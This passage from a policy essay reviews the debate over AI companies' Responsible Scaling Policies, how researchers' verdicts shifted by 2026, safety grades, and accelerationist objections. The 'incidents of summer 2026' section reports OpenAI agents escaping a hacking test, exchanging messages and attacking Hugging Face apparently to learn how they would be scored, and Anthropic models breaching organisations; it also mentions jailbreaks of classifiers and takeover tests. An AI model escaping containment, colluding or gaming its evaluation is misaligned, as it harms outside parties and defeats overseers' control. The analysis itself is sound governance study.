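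Nobody in the exchange could show how much support a pause would have had. One reader told Karnofsky that surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another replied that a pause of more than ten years would have to cover hardware, which would more or less dismantle companies like Nvidia, and that the public would not support the resulting job losses. Both could be right, since people can favour a pause in a survey but oppose the measures needed to enforce it.

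### Whether company practice would lead to law

Hubinger described one way voluntary policies might lead to safety, though he said he did not expect it to happen by default. Companies would first adopt if-then commitments, relying in the early years mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model could do if it tried. Hubinger thought testers could make these evaluations reliable with careful engineering and some extra training of the model. Governments would then take over the companies' system and make it compulsory.

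If later models became able to seize control from people, developers would need to know whether a model would try to, and no reliable test for that existed. Hubinger wanted policies to include an explicit placeholder for such a test until researchers could design one. He hoped the test would require developers to show that they understood a model's internal workings well enough to notice anything wrong with it. If researchers did not make enough progress in time, companies would have to stop building larger models and move people from that work to studying the models they had.

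Hubinger favoured starting with companies because he thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which, say, 80 per cent of firms follow a standard and the rest ignore it. METR expected companies to work out many practical details, such as how often to run tests, that a regulator would otherwise have to invent. Regulators could also hire the people who had done the work. Christiano added that published policies would give outsiders something definite to criticise and would make serious precautions seem normal.

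The evidence for this was thin. Hubinger called voluntary commitments one of the most effective ways, historically, to shape regulation, but gave no example. Christiano wrote that he was no expert on the subject, but that people with more policy experience broadly shared his impression. He also said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

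Campos predicted the opposite. He expected companies to press governments to adopt a weak version of the policies, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation. He thought officials would probably accept, because the difference between a strong policy and a weak one lies in details that RSPs did not quantify. Once a weak law was in place, there might not be time to fix it.

One defender of the policies replied under Campos's post that the existing RSPs were insufficient, but that this was beside the point. As AI became more important to the economy, the defender argued, legislators would keep returning to it and have many chances to improve the law. This part of the disagreement depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives, because legislators could amend a weak law several times in twenty years but might not have time to amend it in three.

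Karnofsky also argued in reply that governments would treat industry standards as a minimum if the public wanted strict rules, and that if it did not, standards that at least included conditions for pausing would be a gain. His argument treats public support as fixed, but Campos worried that reassuring company policies would reduce it.

They also disagreed about whether companies would improve their policies without a law. Campos had often heard people excuse weak commitments as a first version, and he asked for one industry that had substantially raised its standards within five years. He noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes to do so. Karnofsky replied that companies often revise their own policies faster than an industry revises its common standards. But Campos had asked whether policies would become stricter, and faster revision doesn't show that they would.

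### How much risk the policies would remove

Christiano estimated that very good RSPs, properly implemented, could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a disaster. Companies with strict requirements in place by then would either control the danger or, if they clearly could not, stop.

A reader objected that most of the risk depends on how hard alignment is, and that a pause of a few years would make little difference. He thought even a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60 per cent to 50. Christiano answered that very good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely hard, and that his own estimate also assumed international regulation.

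His tenfold figure therefore applies to policies that no company had written, backed by an agreement that no government had signed. For Anthropic's actual RSP, he claimed only a meaningful reduction in risk. Campos complained more generally that when critics attacked the weak policies companies had published, defenders pointed to a framework that would in theory allow strong ones.

Campos's own standard came from industries such as nuclear power. Managers there first decide how much risk is acceptable. They search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, and change the design until the risk falls below the limit. They then keep monitoring the risk and report to the people it affects. American regulators, for example, require reactor designs with an expected core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.

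RSPs set no such limit on the chance of disaster and instead started from particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. METR had suggested a threshold at which a model would let most people with a life sciences degree develop such a weapon about as well as specialists with PhDs could without AI. Campos asked whether a model that let only a tenth of them do so would be acceptable. He also pointed to Anthropic's statement that a level-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. That could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and if a model did survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

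When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers about level-3 models, some put the chance of human extinction above 1 per cent a year, and the highest answer was 5 per cent. Over five years, annual risks of 1 and 5 per cent add up to about 5 and 23 per cent respectively. These were informal answers from acquaintances, so they are weak evidence of the true risk. But readers could not tell from Anthropic's RSP whether the company considered a 1 per cent annual risk acceptable, which was Campos's main complaint.

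Nobody knew how to calculate such a risk. Campos replied that nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had few accidents to learn from, and improved their estimates through practice. But those engineers could work from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and a language model has no comparable parts. An early estimate for AI would have been mostly guesswork, though it might still have been worth publishing, because outsiders can argue with a number more easily than with the word "unlikely". Christiano did give a number. He thought there was a well over 90 per cent chance that Anthropic's level-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he called the tests extremely rough.

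Campos also wanted a systematic search for dangers, because the worst accidents tend to be unexpected. Engineers at Chernobyl, for example, had not thought their accident was possible. Hubinger cared less about which abilities a company tested for, because he expected most dangerous abilities to increase together, so that testing for any one would give warning of the rest. He proposed checking this assumption. Even if he was right, his argument covers only what a model can do, not mistakes by the people running it.

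Campos most sharply criticized an exception METR had suggested. It would let a developer continue past its own limits if it thought the danger from other companies was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its work was no longer safe. METR reasoned that careful companies might otherwise slow down while careless ones raced ahead.

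Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. He thought OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. The duty to tell the government did not reassure him, because a government that had left a company to play the white knight was unlikely to step in. METR thought companies would still have good reason to prepare, because they would want to avoid having to make such an admission. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained only a narrow version of the clause, for extreme emergencies, but in 2026 the company gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment altogether.

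### Who has to prove what

Under an RSP, a company continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous. A defender of the Future of Life Institute's letter argued that developers should instead pause until they had shown an outside body that it was safe to go on. His reason was the uncontrolled race to build larger models without reasonable assurance of safety, so his case for a pause did not depend on any particular dangerous ability.

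A simple if-then commitment and the letter's rule differ most when test results are ambiguous. If a company tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons and the results are unclear, the if-then commitment allows it to continue because the model has not clearly reached the threshold, while the letter's rule requires it to stop. Anthropic's 2024 revision of its framework moved some way towards the stricter rule by treating doubtful cases as over the threshold.

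The same defender's second objection was that a company that decides when to pause also decides when to resume. Competition makes the company reluctant to pause and, once it has paused, gives it a reason to find its safeguards adequate soon afterwards. An outside body would not have that incentive, because it would not lose customers during a pause.

Hubinger also wanted developers to prove safety, but only once models might be able to take over. The letter's defender thought that time might already have come. Karnofsky thought it was hard to rule out catastrophic danger from models only modestly larger than those of 2023, which supported the letter's position. He backed RSPs anyway because he doubted that enough people agreed with him.

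In the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*, Joe Collman pressed Hubinger on dangers that nobody had thought to test for. A company could pass every test and still cause a disaster, so Collman wanted strong evidence that the tests covered every catastrophic danger. Hubinger agreed, and said this was why he put his hopes in tests of whether developers understood their models.

They disagreed about what to do until such tests existed. Collman wanted companies to define the higher safety levels immediately. If they waited, he expected them to choose requirements they already knew they could meet. Hubinger replied that any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game, and that openly leaving the requirement undefined was better than setting a bad one. He may well have been right about the measures available, but a company can still set a bad requirement later. Hubinger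 accepted that companies might reinterpret their promises when it mattered, and said this was partly why he wanted more public scrutiny of RSPs.

Collman also suggested that each company publish separate policies for what it would do alone and what it would do under an agreement. Hubinger thought competition law made such agreements impossible unless the White House created an exemption. In 2026 Anthropic divided its framework in a similar way.

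### The accusation of dishonesty

Leahy and Alfour said they had met many people in AI safety who privately thought AGI progress should stop but publicly promoted RSPs, because a stop seemed infeasible and they wanted to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when every statement was true, because it predictably left people with a false belief.

They thought it did practical damage. When they argued for a stop, people told them that they were a minority even among safety researchers and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They complained that Amodei was using Anthropic's RSP to portray a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position, and that companies were using Christiano's RSPs to "safety-wash" their work. They wanted well-known safety organisations to announce together that AGI progress would stop in a sane world, and safety staff at the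 AI companies to repeat it.

Christiano replied to Leahy and Alfour that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, thought the word "pause" was causing much of the trouble. He doubted that pausing only large training runs would help much. He thought a pause that also stopped chip production would help a great deal, but it would mean asking Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC to more or less shut down. Someone who supported RSPs might therefore not be hiding a simple belief in a pause. On the EA Forum, a reader compared RSP supporters to someone who would like a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance of passing.

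Hubinger made an analogy to climate politics. He thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that climate change was a real danger, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause, even though halving consumption would probably solve the problem. When someone made a similar argument under Christiano's post, a reader replied that an advocate can name both the policy that would solve the problem and the one most likely to work in practice in the same statement.

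Other people accepted part of the criticism. Eli Tyre, who had spoken to a number of people in AI policy while assessing grants, agreed with almost everything in Leahy and Alfour's post except its framing. He thought many people in the field said only true things but left out beliefs that would make them sound extreme. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that such silence makes honesty harder for everyone else, but found the talk of lying and cowardice "off". She had once made very similar complaints, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington. In a follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, the writer was not persuaded by a reader's argument that leaving something out cannot be lying, since courts ask witnesses for "the whole truth" as well as the truth.

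The quarrel became personal. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected that once people treat an opponent's words as a tactic, they can no longer discuss whether the words are true. He also drew attention to Control AI, an initially anonymous campaign against RSPs. It had hired a truck to drive around London's Parliament Square playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The campaign later named its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture.

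Leahy and Alfour's evidence came from private conversations that nobody else could check. The supporter of RSPs they criticised most directly had spoken so openly about the danger that a campaign put his estimate of it on a truck. Their complaint about emphasis was better founded. METR's September post had presented RSPs as a middle way without saying that their designers would consider a global pause safer. Christiano and Karnofsky said this clearly in October, after people asked them to explain their views.

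### What each camp expected

Both camps made predictions, some only implied by what they recommended or feared, and events between 2024 and 2026 tested several of them.

| Subject | Stepping-stone camp | Distraction camp |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Hubinger thought other companies might follow Anthropic if they faced enough pressure. | Campos expected companies, given their record, not to adopt ambitious policies unless governments intervened. |
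| Improvement | METR hoped that practice and outside criticism would strengthen the policies. Karnofsky expected companies to revise theirs faster than industries revise common standards. | Campos doubted that companies would substantially raise their standards within a few years. |
| Law | Christiano expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely. Hubinger hoped governments would make them compulsory and stricter. | Campos expected companies to promote a weak version and governments to be likely to accept it. |
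| Stopping at thresholds | Christiano expected even early policies to make a pause more likely if safeguards were not ready in time. | Collman feared that companies would reinterpret their promises and carry on with government backing. Campos expected any company to be able to justify using METR's exception. |
| Support for a pause | Karnofsky expected wider agreement on a conditional pause than on an immediate one, and better law as a result. Hubinger thought even a full stop would most likely come through RSPs with thresholds that were almost impossible to meet. | Leahy and Alfour expected talk of acceptable scaling to make a stop harder to win. They thought honest, coordinated calls for one would buy more time than any scaling policy. |

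## How safety researchers' verdicts changed from 2024 to 2026

By early 2026, people who had argued over Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs) in 2023 could check their predictions against more than two years of events. Anthropic gave them a reason to do so on 24 February, when it published version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its pause commitment. Karnofsky (2026) defended the change the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and reviewed what he had hoped for in 2023, which was that the policies would push companies to work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and build agreement about which dangers were real. He reported some success with all three, but thought parts of the original design had done harm.

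### Adoption and improvement

METR had thought that more than one developer could realistically have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had policies within eight months, so the policies spread roughly as METR had hoped, although Google DeepMind's first version was loose and is hard to call strong.

Campos had expected companies to avoid ambitious policies unless governments intervened. Most of the later frameworks appeared after the British and South Korean governments had obtained the Seoul promises, so they don't contradict his prediction.

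Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher in the discussion under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments, and that the few that had tried anything similar regretted it. This is an overstatement, because most of the companies METR compared had set conditions for halting development. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

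The best evidence of improvement is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Karnofsky writes that researchers built the company's classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Deploying them also required help from teams with other priorities. Engineers had to fit them into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and partners selling the models had to run the same checks. A public goal, with an officer responsible for it, gave all these people a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

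Habryka doubted that the defence would hinder a serious attacker, and guessed that anyone could jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the defence did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example said that getting past the biological filters had taken more like 40 hours, and that the method no longer worked. Forty hours is not long for someone planning mass murder, but repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

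Anthropic's safeguards thus became stronger while its promises became weaker. The 2023 predictions did not distinguish between safeguards and promises, so METR can cite the stronger safeguards in its favor and Campos can cite the weaker promises. Under Campos's five-year test, AI developers have until 2028 to raise their standards substantially.

Karnofsky was right that companies would revise their policies faster than industries revise common standards, although as an insider he found the process slow. He began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, a year before it appeared.

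### What became law

Christiano had expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and Hubinger had hoped that governments would make them compulsory and then stricter. Governments have since made them compulsory. Karnofsky writes that much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing consists of requiring companies to have something like an RSP. He does not think any government has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions.

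A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the European Union already has such a rule, and asked how it differed from a law that would have stopped Anthropic dropping its promise. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out what the EU AI Act requires of developers, allows them to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. One difference is that the developer makes this determination, using much the same methods as in an RSP. A company that wants to proceed therefore has some room to decide that the risk is acceptable, unless a regulator challenges its reasoning.

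This is close to Campos's prediction that governments would accept a weak version of the policies. It is less clear whether RSPs caused the weakness. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, thought they had contributed. In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he claimed that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to harder rules.

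Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the aim had been to get if-then commitments into law by showing that they worked. He thought this had failed because political will changed, other companies adopted only part of the idea, and precise thresholds proved extremely hard to set years in advance. He considered the discovery about thresholds a kind of success, because a voluntary trial had exposed a bad rule before it became law.

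Karnofsky now thinks the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak when RSPs appeared. If so, that was also when arguing for a milder approach could have done the most to displace it. He doubts that much was lost, because he has seen almost no appetite for laws that would slow AI immediately. Habryka disagrees, and points to proposals to make developers liable for harm and to stop the building of data centres. Those proposals show that some legislators were interested, but such laws are much harder to pass than to propose.

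### Whether anyone stopped

Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would eventually force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market stood at about zero, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had changed the commitment before it could take effect.

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by states at that point. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

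Collman had feared that companies would reinterpret their promises when it mattered, and Campos had expected that any company could justify using METR's exception for dangerous competitors. Both predictions were close, although Anthropic rewrote its policy and never invoked its escape clause. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed the clause, but decided against it because he expected that announcing its use would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient.

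Christiano's hopes had depended on clear signs of danger appearing before a disaster, but the evidence so far has been much less clear. Anthropic turned on its level-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to remain in it for a long time. A company that paused while in the grey zone could not prove to others that it had good reason to.

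Karnofsky also thinks the old commitment made Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He was arguing for a change he had led, but this is still an awkward admission from an insider, and it matches critics' 2023 objections to letting companies judge themselves. He concluded that Anthropic should drop the requirement to stop or slow down, though the same evidence would also support having someone outside the company assess the risks.

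Karnofsky also wrote in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses that summer cast some doubt on this prediction, though they lasted only weeks. Christiano had expected RSPs to make a pause more likely before anyone came to harm. The pauses only weakly support his view, because OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked another company.

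Finally, Karnofsky had expected a conditional pause to win wider agreement than an immediate one, and in a sense it did. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the condition in 2023 was that a model had become too dangerous for its safeguards, whereas in 2026 it was that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would stop together on terms that everyone could verify. The companies had not said what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when to end it.

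Leahy and Alfour had predicted that talk of acceptable scaling would make it harder to get scaling stopped. Testing that prediction would require knowing what governments would have done if RSPs had never existed.

### Reactions to version 3

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked version 3 at first. They worried most that losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic admitted high risk in a report and justified the release anyway.

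They became more positive after studying the policy and comparing it with Anthropic's other options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which it had broadened in the second version of the RSP. Using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The researchers preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and disclose more about its models, as it did.

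This conclusion depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its old promise to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, so in their view Anthropic gave up little. Someone who had put the chance of a pause at 50 per cent would think the new reports were a poor substitute for the promise.

They still thought Anthropic could have promised more by itself, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also thought the company should press harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that companies cannot solve the problem alone. They thought that whether the change did good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. The weakened pledges that the Future of Life Institute found in July are the reaction they feared, though the institute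 does not show that the other companies were following Anthropic.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but he thought it should still face consequences for breaking it. Karnofsky had asked readers to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replied that the expectation of public anger had enforced the commitment. If nobody is angry when a company breaks a promise, its next promise will be worth less. This seems right to me as a matter of incentives, even if version 3 is the better policy.

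The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company "to a mast". He cited an exchange in which Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had been describing what the policy said and had made no claim about whether it would change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

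Thomas thought Habryka had picked a bad example but was right about the general impression. He wrote that Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Habryka said Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper mostly supports this. It describes companies delaying a model if its safeguards are not ready, but also suggests an escape clause in case a less careful rival is close to overtaking them.

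Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's experiment in self-restraint was over, and that the company should say it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

METR's reaction was milder. Chris Painter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had gone into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm because there is no fixed threshold. Beth Barnes, also of METR, wrote under Karnofsky's post that METR's purpose was to keep working out how dangerous AI systems are and to explain the answer. She acknowledged that she might have emphasised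 conditional commitments more in the past.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' overall safety practices in six subjects, one of which is their frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the subjects they knew, with no fixed weight for any indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each subject, then averaged the subject grades to get each company's overall grade.

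The institute took its indicators for judging frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own framework ratings. They cover how a company looks for risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what safeguards it applies, and who is responsible for managing the risks and who checks that work. The approach is similar to the one Campos took from nuclear power in 2023. SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the institute's experts did the grading.

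| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Frameworks were among the categories where the leading companies scored better. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Fortune (2025) had reported Ds and Fs in that category in the previous edition too.

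The experts' complaints about frameworks were already familiar in 2023. They wanted numerical thresholds, independent audits, and clarity about who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The reviewers described the weakened pause pledges as a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.

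Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The overall grades changed less than this suggests, but each is an average over six subjects and can hide a large change in one promise. Anthropic stayed at C+, Meta rose from D to D+, and OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, scoring 2.28 when it needed 2.3 to keep its grade. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic had received a C and Meta had failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

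The grades also have limits as evidence. The institute cannot verify what companies report, and it does not grade how well they protect model weights because they rarely disclose this. It also has its own position, and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. This indicator is too small a part of the total to explain the low marks, but a reader who opposes such a ban might discount them slightly.

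### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

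Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies had frameworks, and in both cases the harm came from testing, which frameworks rely on to discover danger early. Hubinger had hoped that a test for one dangerous ability would give warning of the others. That was little help here, because OpenAI was already testing the ability that caused the harm, and the containment around the test failed.

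Company leaders took the incidents as a reason to tighten both their own rules and the industry's. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely within the company. Anthropic's risk reports partly do this, but a periodic report will not stop an agent in the middle of a test.

### Why people changed their minds

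The table gives the first and latest verdicts on record. A blank means this report includes no verdict on the frameworks from that period.

| Who | First verdict | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | October 2023: a good compromise that could widen support for a conditional pause | February 2026: committing to pause alone was never a good idea, but public goals and risk reports can reduce risk |
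| Hubinger | October 2023: good RSPs are the way to get a pause | Early 2026: the case for RSPs is weaker because strict regulation is now very unlikely |
| Christiano | October 2023: very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but cannot replace regulation | |
| METR | September 2023: a promising step that would not contain the risks by itself | Early 2026 (Painter): more openness is welcome, but danger may now rise without setting off an alarm |
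| Campos | October 2023: poor risk management that may lead to weak law | |
| Leahy and Alfour | October 2023: a way for companies to keep scaling | |
| Habryka | 2023, by his own later account: governments should slow AI directly | Early 2026: "If-then commitments are dead" |
| Williams and Freund | Early 2026: rather negative about version 3 | By March 2026: more positive on balance |
| Mowshowitz | | April 2026: Anthropic was right to be honest, but broke promises that people relied on |

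Changed jobs explain little of this. Hubinger worked at Anthropic throughout. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for version 3 the next month, but he had proposed an escape clause before he took the job. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that so few people had mentioned his financial interest in Anthropic, but Karnofsky already had that interest in 2023, when he supported the stricter approach. His new position did let him see the old policy's drawbacks for Anthropic more directly than its benefits to people outside.

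New facts mattered more for Karnofsky than for Williams and Freund. He had not expected that the grey zone would last so long or that a commitment would distort the company's judgement of its own models. Williams and Freund changed their minds mostly by thinking longer about the same document.

Most people who lost confidence in RSPs, however, said they did so because the law they had hoped for now looked out of reach. Hubinger said his case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning the policies into regulation. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. The researcher davidad thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as steps towards an international agreement. He no longer found such an agreement plausible, so he now thought racing was the right move.

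Habryka accepted much of the same evidence but reached the opposite conclusion, that people should give up on conditional promises and ask governments to slow AI directly. Karnofsky replied that the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. They disagreed about which policy was less likely to work when governments were unwilling to act, and neither policy had been adopted in a strong enough form to settle the question.

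The alternatives changed again later in the year, when company leaders began asking for common limits and mandatory rules. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (2026) that by December OpenAI had announced it would admit at least some form of embedded evaluators. He also reported, in *AI #195* (2026), that Christiano had gone on a podcast in November to warn about how quickly AI was advancing. If Hubinger's case for RSPs weakened because strict regulation looked impossible, governments would partly restore it by acting on the company leaders' requests.

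## Why accelerationists object to safety frameworks

Accelerationists worry that governments will turn voluntary frameworks into strict law, whereas many safety researchers lost confidence in the frameworks because governments had not done so. Some accelerationists also think a company should not slow down for safety even when no law requires it to.

The best-known accelerationist texts contain little about safety frameworks. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, published his main essay on AI three months before Anthropic published the first framework. Applying his arguments to company policies requires some inference, and several of them are stronger objections to laws than to voluntary policies.

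### Opposing all restraint, or only the state's

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, comes closest to rejecting all restraint. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos. Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its theory two months later in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that physics favours matter that captures energy and makes more of itself, that life and intelligence grew out of this tendency, and that people should help it along. They call this following the "will of the universe".

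Accelerationists argue on practical grounds that competition finds uses for a new technology better than central control does. They say regulators see only part of a complicated, changing system and rely on simple models that go wrong. To support this, they cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which holds that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it.

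Suppose half of an industry grows by 20 per cent a year and the other half does not grow, so average growth is 10 per cent. After a year the growing half makes up about 55 per cent of the industry, and average growth rises to about 11 per cent. If a regulator had made every firm grow at the average rate, average growth would have stayed at 10 per cent.

One weakness in this argument is that competition selects for growth, and a firm with a dangerous product may grow fastest until the product does harm. Variation also helps only if someone survives the failures. A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* objects that a tendency in the universe is not good merely because it exists. A reader of the original e/acc notes gives the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her death would return her nutrients to the universe.

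Beff Jezos and bayeslord also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they would be content for intelligence to continue in machines. Some critics take this as indifference to human extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls that a smear and says Beff Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thinks the main disagreement is over whether markets alone will make AI behave well.

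Even this philosophy is not clearly an argument against voluntary frameworks, since twelve companies with twelve different policies are a fair example of the variation its proponents recommend. It is a stronger argument against a common limit for the whole industry, such as the one Pachocki proposed.

Andreessen (2023) goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, objecting to "any deceleration" of AI. By this standard, a company does wrong if it holds back its own model, even voluntarily. He also says that a campaign against technology operates under names including "risk management" and "trust and safety", and he lists Beff Jezos first among his "patron saints".

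Four months earlier, Andreessen (2023) had taken a narrower position in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which mainly attacks people who want new laws. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, the essay ends by proposing that large and small companies build AI aggressively, that governments and companies work together on the risks, and that nobody let the large companies use the state to protect themselves from competition. Someone could accept all of this and still welcome a company's tests of its models for dangerous abilities.

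David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump White House's "AI and Crypto Czar", made a similar argument in 2025. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes a post in which he objected to Anthropic's support for AI regulation in Democratic states such as California and wrote that "the real issue is not research".

A company could largely satisfy Sacks by keeping its framework voluntary and staying out of politics, but the manifesto's objection would still apply if the framework ever delayed or withheld a model.

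### What a delay would cost

In the manifesto, Andreessen argues on moral grounds that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down kills people. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) says this would have been a powerful argument if he had not gone on to list his enemies.

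He gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose faster AI would save one million lives a year. A six-month delay would then cost 500,000 lives. About eight billion people are alive, and 500,000 is one in 16,000 of them. If the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000, it saves more lives on average than it costs. In general,

break-even cut in risk = (lives saved per year × years of delay) / people alive

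| Length of delay | Lives lost to the delay (invented) | Cut in extinction risk that would make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | about 38,000 | about 1 in 210,000 |
| Six months | 500,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Ten years | 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| Fifty years | 50 million | 1 in 160 |

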